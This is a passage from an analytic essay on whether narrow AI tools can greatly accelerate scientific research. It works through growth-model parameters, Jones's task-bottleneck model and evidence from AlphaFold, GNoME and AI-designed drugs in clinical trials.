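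The same reasoning applies to research if its tasks combine in a similar way. Suppose the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, so that effective research input quadruples whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. The human share must then halve every five years for tools to supply 28% growth a year. If people perform 80% of research tasks now, that share must fall to 40% in five years, 20% in ten, 10% in fifteen and 5% in twenty.

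On these assumptions, narrow tools can sustain very fast growth for a while, but only by taking over more of the tasks left to people, until the tools are no longer narrow. Developers will presumably automate the easy tasks first. By the time people do only a twentieth of the work, most of what they still do will probably be choosing problems and deciding what to believe. Machines that also did those tasks would amount to a general AI researcher. Trammell and Korinek note that technology also creates new tasks, so someone who counts only today's tasks may underestimate how much is left to automate.

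Automating the last research tasks does not guarantee explosive growth. Suppose machines do all of the research, but producing goods still requires people. If knowledge doubles, output roughly doubles, so the economy can afford twice as many research machines. But with β at 3.1, maintaining the growth rate after that doubling takes nearly nine times (2^3.1) as much research input, so the feedback loop is much too weak to sustain itself. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research in this way would raise long-run growth only 1.5 times, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

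The loop is stronger if machines also do more of the work of producing goods, because extra output then builds capital that produces still more output. In a version that Trammell and Korinek draw from Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth becomes explosive when

(capital's exponent in research) ÷ (1 − capital's exponent in production) > β

With research fully automated and β at 3.1, explosive growth requires capital's exponent in production to exceed about 0.68. In a competitive economy, this exponent equals capital's share of income, which is now about one third. Explosive growth would therefore depend on automating much of the ordinary economy as well as science. Tools that improve AI might form a stronger feedback loop, because chip and software research have shown better returns than research in general.

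Businesses' incentives could also weaken the effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which partly automating research slows growth. Innovation takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. New products then replace old ones sooner, so companies have less time to profit from success at the other stage and invest less in it. This result depends on how innovators earn their money, but it shows that speeding up one stage of research doesn't always speed up the whole process.

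### How uncertain φ is

All of these results depend on φ, which economists measure badly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that it is often unclear which research to count. For progress in chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this faster growth makes the returns to research look worse.

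Bloom and colleagues had the same problem. They wanted to study the falling price of light but could not assemble a data series covering all the relevant research, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Their published cases are limited to those with usable data, which may not be typical.

Output is no easier to measure. Economists can't observe an economy's productivity directly, so they infer it from models, which differ in how much growth they attribute to new ideas. If part of past growth came from putting workers and capital to better use, for example, ideas grew more slowly than the usual figures suggest and research achieved less. Short records are also hard to interpret because progress can come in sudden jumps, as when developers added neural networks to the chess program Stockfish in 2020. Erdil and colleagues find that in many practical cases no measure of research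 effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is a good reason to distrust precise values of φ, but not to think research is useless.

Some evidence suggests φ is higher than −2.1. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis by Neves and Sequeira, who combined many estimates and found that a growing stock of ideas makes further ideas only slightly harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research took in a larger share of the population. After allowing for this, they put the ratio of λ to β at about three fifths instead of one third.

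| φ | Basis | Time for half the extra growth to fade after one doubling | Eventual extra knowledge | Growth in effective research input needed for lasting 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | Bloom and colleagues, λ = 1 | 13 years | 25% | 31% a year |
| −0.7 | Ekerdt and Wu, λ = 1 | 24 years | 52% | 17% a year |
| 0.5 | Assumed by Besiroglu and colleagues | 81 years | 300% | 5% a year |
| 1 | Assumed by Agrawal and colleagues | never | no limit | none |

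If researchers duplicate each other's work, a tool's effect would also fade more slowly. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio is still about one third, φ is around −0.5, and a tool that doubles the productivity term eventually adds 56% to knowledge instead of 25%.

For any φ below 1, one tool has only a level effect. But if half the extra growth takes 81 years to fade, a forecaster looking a few decades ahead can treat it almost as a growth effect. Someone who believes φ is 0.5 should be much more impressed by a few excellent tools than someone who believes it is −2.1. The lower value seems safer for the whole economy because it comes from the long record of rising research effort and flat growth. Ekerdt and Wu's correction is plausible, though, and would roughly halve the rate at which tools must keep improving.

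The economy-wide value of φ may also be a poor guide to any particular field. Charles Jones reports a φ of about 0.8 for Moore's law, which implies that a single doubling of research productivity would eventually make chips 32 times denser (five extra doublings) than they would otherwise have been. His values for corn and soybeans imply that the same improvement would eventually raise yields by only 10% to 12%. The figure for chips is probably too high, because it attributes to chip researchers all the gains their industry got from research elsewhere. If those spillovers were large, a tool that helped only chip researchers would achieve much less.

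## How bottlenecks inside research limit a superhuman tool

A tool that doubles the productivity of one research task usually does much less for the whole project. Chemists who can predict a protein's shape in minutes still have to make a drug that acts on it and test the drug in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones worked out how much such bottlenecks matter in the 2025 paper that sets a tenfold threshold for transformative AI.

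His model divides research into tasks for people and tasks for machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. How much AI speeds up research depends on the fraction of tasks that machines perform (the automation share), how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a number called θ (theta), which measures how strongly a weak result on one task holds back the rest.

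### Three ways to take an average

The simple idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity. Jones replaces it with an average of the output of all the tasks:

rate of progress = constant × (level already reached)^φ × [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

The last part is a generalised mean. To calculate it, one raises each task's output to the power θ, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/θ. If θ is 1, this gives the arithmetic mean. As θ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which for 1 and 100 is the reciprocal of the average of 1 and 0.01, or about 1.98.

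| Output of two tasks | Arithmetic mean (θ = 1) | Geometric mean (θ = 0) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 and infinity | infinity | infinity | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is suited to averaging the speeds of steps that follow one another. If a driver covers half of a journey at 50 km an hour and the other half instantly, the average speed is only 100 km an hour, because the slow half still takes the same time. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applied the same arithmetic to cancer research. If scientists became infinitely productive at half of the tasks and no better at the others, their average productivity would only double.

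The model assumes θ is below 0, so a project also produces nothing if any one task fails completely, just as a rocket without an engine can't fly, however good its other parts are.

### Making one task free

The doubling in the cancer example assumes that nobody moves money or people from the finished tasks to the unfinished ones. In the full model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks to make the fastest possible progress. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine costs less per unit of output than a person. If a researcher who earns $60 an hour solves three problems an hour, each solution costs $20. A machine that solves the same problems for $5 each has a fourfold cost advantage.

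Suppose θ is −1 and a project takes 100 days. If the laboratory has divided its budget in the best way, a task that takes 5% of the spending also takes 5 of the 100 days. If a perfect tool does that task instantly and for free, the other tasks still take 95 days, so the project goes 1/0.95 times as fast, a gain of about 5%. But the laboratory can also spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks. Each then gets 1/0.95 times as much money and finishes correspondingly sooner, which shortens the project to about 90 days and makes progress 1/0.95², or about 1.11, times as fast.

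A perfect tool for a task that takes 5% of research spending therefore speeds up research by about 11%. About half of that gain depends on moving the freed money to other tasks. A laboratory that can't turn a spare technician or an idle instrument to other work speeds up by only about 5%.

If a tool makes a task that takes a share s of spending κ times as cost-effective, the general result for θ = −1 is

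speed-up = 1 ÷ [1 − s × (1 − 1/√κ)]²

For the 5% task, a tool ten times as good as the old method gives 7% faster progress, one a hundred times as good gives nearly 10%, and an infinitely good one gives 11%. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, because after that the task takes up so little of the budget that improving it further hardly matters.

If φ is −2.1, an 11% gain across all research would also fade, eventually leaving knowledge about 3.4% higher than without it. That is a little over three years of progress at 1% a year.

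### What perfect machines could achieve

The same reasoning applies to groups of tasks. With θ at −1, making any group free speeds up research by a factor of 1 divided by the square of the remaining tasks' share of spending. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones usually assumes that machines account for the other third. The 5% row is a separate illustration, but the other rows with this split follow from his formulas.

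| Tasks that become free | Share of spending left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One task that takes 5% of spending | 95% | 1.11 times |
| Half of all machine tasks | 83% | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 33% | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 times |

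If machines became infinitely productive at everything they now do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. This overestimates what AI could do, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that better software cannot replace. Jones therefore also considers the case where AI performs only half of the machine tasks, which would make research 1.44 times as fast. With the capital shares of 3% to 20% that are usual in American science and engineering, infinitely productive machines would make research only 1.06 to 1.56 times as fast.

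Taking over human tasks matters much more. A tenfold speed-up requires spending to fall to 32% of its original level, so AI would have to take over about 53% of the human tasks if machines were perfect, and more if they were only very good. Jones assumes that machines already perform half of all tasks, and finds that a tenfold speed-up then requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if they take over 60% of human tasks, or about ten times as productive if they take over 80%. If machines took over everything but became no more productive on average, research would speed up only 2.25 times.

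These thresholds are encouraging for the tool-driven route in one way, because a tenfold acceleration doesn't require AI to do all of a scientist's work. But the 53% figure assumes that telescopes, buildings and laboratory materials also become free. If half of the machine spending goes to such things and doesn't change, AI has to take over about 78% of human tasks, perfectly and at no cost.

A general AI researcher faces some of the same limits. Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones calculates that even these systems could not produce a tenfold acceleration if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. With the same θ, suppose physical work takes 40% of a field's spending. General AI researchers who made everything else free would speed up the field 6.25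 times, which is still short of tenfold. If narrow tools also left judgement and planning to people, and that work took another 20% of spending, the field would speed up only 2.8 times.

Smaller accelerations can still be very valuable. Jones gives the example of productivity growth rising from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about 1.44 times as fast. If that lasted for 150 years, living standards would be roughly 50 times today's. For the higher rate to last, however, the tools would have to keep improving and work across enough of the economy to overcome the bottlenecks between sectors.

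### The evidence for θ

All these results are sensitive to θ. In general, the speed-up from making tasks free is 1/s^(1 + 1/|θ|), where s is the remaining share of spending. The exponent is 2 when θ is −1, 3 when θ is −½ and 5 when θ is −¼.

| θ | Speed-up from freeing a 5% task | Speed-up from freeing all machine tasks | Human tasks AI must also take over for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
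| −¼ | 1.29 times | 7.6 times | 5% |
| −½ | 1.17 times | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 1.11 times | 2.25 times | 53% |
| −2 | 1.08 times | 1.8 times | 68% |

The most direct estimate comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They estimated θ in a production function of this kind, separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in the inputs to each piece of work. According to Jones, θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field.

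The inputs in that study were people, though, and Jones applies the result to machines, arguing that the same analytic principles hold. They may, but plentiful predictions might not make up for scarce experiments in the way that a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Members of a team can quietly take over one another's work, so the study could understate the bottlenecks between a program and a laboratory bench. It could also overstate them, because scientists can redesign a project around plentiful predictions, for example by screening a million candidates on a computer instead of thinking hard about ten. They might need years to learn to do this, and a study of human teams would not detect it. It is hard to say which error is larger.

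Amdahl's law, from computer science, is another reason to expect a value near −1. If a program runs for 100 seconds and engineers make a 40-second part of it instantaneous, the program still takes 60 seconds, so it runs only 1.67 times as fast. The program's overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This must hold for a fixed program because the running times of its parts add up. The law is only an analogy for research, where people can reorder steps, do several at once or drop some.

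The history of computing offers a much larger test. In his 2026 talk, Jones observed that statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, while doing it by hand would take him a lifetime and he would make mistakes. Yet economists do not seem to understand the economy ten times as fast as before, though he acknowledged that such progress is hard to measure. He made a similar point about astronomy, where telescopes greatly extend human sight but dark matter and dark energy remain puzzling.

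He also said that computers perform about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago. If tasks combined as a geometric mean, an improvement of that size in a task that took 5% of research spending would have made research seven times as fast. With θ at −1, it would have made research only 1.11 times as fast. Nobody has noticed a sevenfold acceleration, so strong bottlenecks seem more likely.

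But the growing difficulty of finding ideas could have hidden much of the acceleration from computers. It probably cancelled out the 23-fold rise in American researchers, which did not speed up growth either. Jones's reasoning about computers would instead imply that researchers contribute almost nothing. The history of computing is therefore good evidence against an arithmetic mean, under which a 10^17-fold improvement would have been impossible to miss, but it cannot distinguish a θ of −1 from a θ of −½, because the difference for a small task is only between 11% and 17%.

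The way mistakes compound also supports a negative θ. If a project has 50 essential steps and each is 98% reliable, all of them succeed only 36% of the time, even though 98% would be a very good score on a mathematics test, where marks are averaged. People then have to check the work, which is another task the tool has not removed.

θ is very probably below 0, and −1 is a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty is large enough to matter for forecasts. If θ is −½, AI needs to take over only 30% of human tasks for a tenfold acceleration, given perfect machines. A collection of narrow tools might do that long before a general AI researcher exists.

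### New tools, new tasks

In a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) considers particle physics. As Jones summarises it, computing radically improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still perform a high share of the important ones. New tools can also create new tasks for people, which limits the overall share that machines perform. Hall also examines how to measure spending shares, on which most of the model's results depend.

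In *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics*, Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can extract more information from experimental data and shorten the time between collecting data and making a discovery. They also expect experiments already running or under construction to define the field's scientific output for the next several decades. Better analysis will get more out of those experiments, but physicists will still have to wait for them to produce the data.

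The new tasks Hall describes make the automation share harder to forecast. If tools free 30% of research spending and θ is −1, research becomes about twice as fast. If new human tasks then use up half that saving, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast. For example, a program that proposes thousands of promising materials leaves chemists to decide which ones to make. They presumably take on the extra work because it improves their results, so the lost speed isn't all waste.

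### Tools that make other work unnecessary

Defenders of the tool-driven route can object that the 5% example leaves out the experiments that better predictions can make unnecessary. Suppose choosing which compounds to test takes 5% of a project's spending and testing them takes 60%. At a constant rate of spending, a tool that chooses compounds for free, but no better than people do, speeds up the project by about 5%. If its choices also halve the number of tests chemists need for each success, the project goes 1.54 times as fast. If they need only a tenth as many, it goes 2.4 times as fast.

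The model allows for this, since fewer tests per success means higher productivity in testing. The objection is therefore about which tasks a tool affects, and it is a good one because spending on the task a tool performs can greatly understate the tool's value.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason for optimism about research tools. They argue that the effect of most innovations on productivity growth fades once everyone has adopted them, but that "inventions in the method of invention" have long-lasting effects on growth. These inventions make research and development more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Telescopes and microscopes improve observation, yet Jones cites them as evidence of bottlenecks. Both views could be right, because biologists can keep finding new questions with microscopes for centuries without biology ever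 becoming ten times as fast.

To show that a tool removes the need for other work, its developers would have to compare whole projects and find that those using the tool need fewer experiments per confirmed result, at the same standard of proof. They would also have to show that scientists, and regulators where safety is at stake, accept the tool's predictions in place of experiments. Jones doubts that protein structures alone can remove the need for other work in drug discovery, because so many of the later steps are experimental.

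### Research done entirely on computers

Jones expects much weaker limits in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is cognitive. AI can in principle do any of the tasks there, and researchers don't have to wait for physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture. He thinks superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in these fields, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

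This is a strong argument for AI in general, but only a partial one for narrow tools. Without laboratory work, AI could take over a larger share of the tasks, but they would depend on one another just as much, as Amdahl's law shows for software itself. As long as the tools are narrow, people still choose the problems, connect the steps and judge the results.

If that human work takes 20% of a field's spending and tools make everything else free, research goes 25 times as fast, or 6.25 times as fast if the share is 40%. With θ at −1, a tenfold acceleration requires human direction to take less than 32% of spending. In practice the share would have to be even lower, because algorithm designers must also pay for the computation they use to test their ideas.

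A field could measure this fairly easily by recording how its researchers spend their time. Jones also suggests using AI benchmarks, if their designers break real research into separate tasks. He cites PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that examiners can grade individually. The best AI system in that 2025 study could replicate 21% of the work. Current systems are much more capable, but the method is still useful. Researchers could estimate the automation share by comparing costs on each task, and they could estimate θ for machines as well as people by varying the quality of some inputs. A replication benchmark would not measure how well AI chooses problems, because the original authors already chose them.

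### Many tools together

Scientists can also use many tools at once. If each tool makes a different 5% of research spending free, each one speeds up research by more than the one before. The first speeds it up by 11%. The eleventh cuts the remaining spending from 50% to 45% of the original, which speeds up research by a further 23%. Fourteen such tools would make research about 11 times as fast. A forecaster who looked only at the first few tools would badly underestimate the effect of the later ones.

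However, tools with no cost and no errors are unrealistic. If each of the fourteen tools were a hundred times as cost-effective as the method it replaced, research would be about 7 times as fast. If each were only ten times as cost-effective, research would be less than 4 times as fast, and speeding it up tenfold would require such a tool for every task, including choosing problems.

Anyone who forecasts tenfold acceleration from many narrow tools has to show that the tools together cover at least two thirds of a field's research spending, after counting the cost of checking their output and moving it from one tool to the next. Ten successful tools that all predict molecular properties may cover much the same small share of that spending, so a long list of successes is not enough.

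## What specialised scientific tools have achieved so far

When people call a scientific tool a success, they may mean that it does its own task well, that its users publish more, that they make discoveries other people can use, or that it has led to a finished product. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and a tool can easily achieve the earlier ones without the later ones. Researchers have studied AlphaFold most closely, because its task is clearly defined and its predictions became available almost overnight in July 2021. The best evidence on finished products comes from drugs that AI helped design, because they must pass the same clinical trials as any other drug.

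### Performance on the task

Before Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2 in 2020, determining the structure of one protein could cost $100,000 or more, and biologists had determined about 130,000 different structures in five decades. AlphaFold's public database offers predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In the contest that made the system famous, its predictions were comparable in accuracy to experiments.

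AlphaFold's predictions contain errors, including some in the parts it rates as most reliable. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a careful comparison of around 100 predicted and experimental structures. That comparison led to an estimate that about 10% of the amino acids (the units that make up a protein) that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a chemist may need to know its shape when a particular drug is attached.

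The economists Hill and Stein looked for a decline in experimental work on protein structures after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 and did not find one. Biologists kept depositing experimental structures in the main public archive at about the same rate, and leading journals kept publishing them. For over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the study, biologists had collected the data after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. This suggests that predictions are not as good as experiments for every purpose, although Hill and Stein acknowledge that some biologists may simply want to keep doing the work they trained for, even if it has become less useful.

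One step of the experiment did change. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and work out what structure would produce the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before 2021, that structure had to come from an earlier experiment, but now researchers can start from a prediction. Among proteins with no similar protein in the archive, the share of structures worked out from such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. Researchers still had to grow the crystals and take them to an X-ray facility, which may be why the easier last step did not lead to noticeably more structures.

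### More papers

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compares researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists. It uses records of about 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, and matches researchers with similar histories. It also makes the same comparison for researchers who built on other leading methods in the field, only some of which use AI.

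The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline, a bigger difference than for the other methods, but published only 2.5% more papers. For whole laboratories, the difference in papers was 5.1% and only marginally significant. Papers that built on AlphaFold received 28.9% more citations, but papers that built on the other leading methods had a similar advantage.

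It is hard to know how much of this AlphaFold caused. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson inferred use from citations, so some of their "users" may have cited AlphaFold without using it. Researchers also chose whether to adopt it, and a large new grant could have led a laboratory both to adopt AlphaFold and to submit more structures. Matching laboratories by their past output can't fully correct for this, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish strict causal links.

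The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the methodology. Google DeepMind (2025) then announced that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see an increase of over 40%" in their submissions of novel structures. That wording suggests the tool caused the increase, which the study could not show.

An increase of over 40% among users can also be consistent with an unchanged total for the field, because users are still a minority. In the preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers that cited AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold really did make those researchers 47% more productive, then without it they would have supplied about 14 structures for every 20.5 they did supply, and the field's total would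 have been about 7% lower. Hill and Stein could easily have missed a change of that size among the ordinary fluctuations. If some of the difference between users and non-users existed before AlphaFold, the effect on the field was smaller still.

Comparisons between users and non-users can be even more misleading when they cover all of science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. When they checked its choices against those of experts, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed papers and false alarms. According to the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research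 leaders 1.4 years earlier.

AI alone is unlikely to have tripled anyone's output, because scientists in large, well-funded groups probably adopt it sooner and would publish more anyway. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers with similar histories, they found a 2.5% difference in papers, far smaller than the 202% figure. They studied a different tool in a different field, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

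Hao and colleagues also found drawbacks for science as a whole. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* describes the concern as a drift towards the areas with the most data. Each scientist benefits from working where the tools work best, but questions with little data may then get less attention than they deserve.

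Some critics argue that AI could raise the number of papers without raising the rate of progress. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, complains that companies and funders treat AI as a "magic accelerant". He quotes an analysis that compares this to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth". If the tollbooth is the time scientists have to read and check each other's work, tripling the number of papers leaves each one with a third of the attention. Good results would be harder to notice and bad ones would take longer to catch, so science could slow down.

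The best evidence against narrowing comes from AlphaFold's own field. Sun and colleagues examined 245,396 experimental structures and measured how often biologists chose proteins unlike any studied before. The share of such proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were confident, which makes a coincidence less likely.

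Sun and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how scientists choose projects. Suppose a biologist has an 80% chance of success with a familiar protein and a 20% chance with an obscure one. A tool that raises these chances to 90% and 60% makes the obscure protein a much better choice than before, while one that raises them to 95% and 21% makes the familiar protein more attractive. AlphaFold seems to be the first kind of tool, because it learned patterns that hold even for proteins with no close relatives in its training data.

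Hao and colleagues could be right about AI in general while AlphaFold is an exception, but their finding doesn't show that AI slows science. A 4.63% contraction is small, and scientists may crowd into a topic because it is fruitful. The argument about reading time is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect on progress. The critics do establish that paper counts are poor evidence of acceleration.

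### Discoveries that other people can use

A protein's shape is mainly useful to the many biologists who want to find out what the protein does. Hill and Stein tested whether AlphaFold helped these biologists by comparing proteins rather than scientists. Only about 8% of the proteins in their database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for those proteins, but it gave the rest a structure for the first time. If AlphaFold stimulates research, the number of papers about this larger group should have grown faster after 2021.

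After AlphaFold, research on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins with solved ones, excluding papers that report structures. In 2024 alone, the relative increase was 35% to 40%. Research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before AlphaFold. By 2024, papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in a separate collection of biomedical papers, where the share devoted to genes without an experimental structure was more than 5 percentage points higher by 2025 than it would otherwise have been.

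This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of users with non-users, since scientists' ambition and funding did not determine which proteins already had structures. But it measures a relative change, not the total amount of research. If biologists wrote 100 papers a year on each group and then shifted nine of them from solved proteins to unsolved ones, the unsolved group would have about 20% more papers than the solved group, while the total stayed the same. The shift could still be valuable if the neglected proteins turn out to matter, but it would not mean that biology had become 20% faster.

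The effect also does not seem to have reached medicine yet. An early step in developing a drug is to test whether small molecules attach to the protein the drug is meant to act on. Hill and Stein found no significant increase by 2024 in published tests of this kind on proteins with newly predicted structures, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. They suggest that before starting a drug project, a company needs to know what the protein does and whether it causes disease, as well as its structure. Finding that out takes years of work with cells and animals. Some of that work is now under way, so drug research may increase later.

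Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's results on medicine are more favourable but inconsistent. Papers that built on AlphaFold were almost twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article. However, the researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold had no significant gain in clinical citations overall. Papers and researchers that built on AlphaFold were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to be cited in a patent, about the same increase as for other leading methods. In a later commentary, the Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". By March 2025, its researchers could link only 267 clinical articles and 607 patents directly to AlphaFold, compared with nearly 41,000 papers.

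In materials science, predictions have been harder to turn into usable discoveries. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that GNoME, a tool that predicts which crystals would be stable, had found 2.2 million candidate structures, including about 380,000 that it predicted to be the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This was good evidence that the predictions could be right, but those laboratories hadn't needed GNoME to find the materials. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some were minor variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

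This dispute is partly about what counts as a discovery. A crystal can improve a battery only if a laboratory can make it, it has the right electrical properties and it is cheap enough to manufacture. GNoME predicts whether a crystal is stable, which is usually necessary for meeting these requirements but not sufficient.

A widely cited 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student appeared to measure how much an AI tool had helped scientists in a large materials laboratory. In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and it asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, added that they were worried about its influence on projections of AI's effects on science. The paper's figures are not usable as evidence, so any forecast that relies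 on them needs other support.

### Drugs in clinical trials

According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), no drug that AI discovered or designed had received full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026. The first may be zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, which has completed large Phase III trials, the last stage before approval. Takeda (2026), the company that owns it, reported that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. In a later trial against Sotyktu, a newer competitor, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. The FDA aims to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

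How much AI contributed is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI", which could mean anything from a small contribution to a decisive one. The drug blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, so people already had good reason to think this approach would help. AI did not find a new treatment strategy, though it may have helped chemists find a better molecule.

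Rentosertib, a drug for a progressive scarring of the lungs, is a clearer example of AI's contribution. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK that, according to the trial's lead investigator, no one had previously linked to fibrosis, and then used generative AI to design the molecule. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that after a 12-week Phase IIa trial, patients on the dose the company highlighted, 60 mg a day, could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start. That is encouraging in a disease that usually gets worse, but 12 weeks is short. The company plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks in the Phase III trial, which the first patients entered in September 2026.

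Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that did not get beyond an early trial. IntuitionLabs notes that Schrödinger, which designs drugs with computers, halted a candidate in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

Individual successes and failures are weak evidence of whether AI improves a drug's odds of success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to calculate success rates. In Phase I, where researchers mainly check safety in a small group of people, 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded. In Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% did. Whether 40% is good depends on the industry average used for comparison. The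 economics publication ProMarket gives a higher Phase II average than the data firm PitchBook, whose figures appear in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | Industry average (ProMarket) | Industry average (PitchBook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 80–90% | about 50% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | about 40% | about 40% | 29% |
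| Both stages, using midpoints | 34% | 20% | 15% |

Multiplying the rates suggests that an AI-discovered drug is 1.7 to 2.2 times as likely as an ordinary one to get through both stages. A company would need about three candidates for each success, instead of five to seven. If Phase III success stayed at its usual rate, AI-discovered drugs would have the same advantage in reaching approval.

The samples are too small for much confidence in this. Jayatunga and colleagues had only about two dozen molecules, and PitchBook counted just ten completed trials. Four successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The companies may also have begun with easier targets. Bilodeau warns that the Phase I advantage might not last in later testing, and the published report on rentosertib's trial acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about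 as often as others. The most natural interpretation is that AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at choosing which biological process to interfere with, which is the less understood of the two problems.

Trials also limit how quickly any discovery can reach patients. Bilodeau cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts, if all goes well. That is at least a fifth of a 15-year development, not counting earlier trials. If trials and regulatory review take half of the 15 years, a tool that made all the preceding work instantaneous would only halve the time to a finished drug. AI cannot shorten a 52-week treatment period, though it might help researchers find an earlier sign that the treatment is working.

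A long delay does not by itself limit the number of new drugs approved each year. If tools doubled the supply of good candidates and companies ran twice as many trials, approvals would eventually double even though each drug took as long as before. But companies would have to pay for the extra trials and find patients for them. Tools that raise the success rate avoid this problem because they yield more drugs from the same number of trials.

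### What the results imply for the tool-driven route

AlphaFold alone shows that tools can far exceed human performance on some research tasks. No biologist could work out 200 million protein structures, or even one in a few minutes, and the predictions are accurate enough for experimenters to build on. The other examples are weaker. GNoME proposes crystals faster than any chemist, but people dispute their value. The drug results suggest that AI-designed molecules are somewhat better than those designed by human chemists, but not far better.

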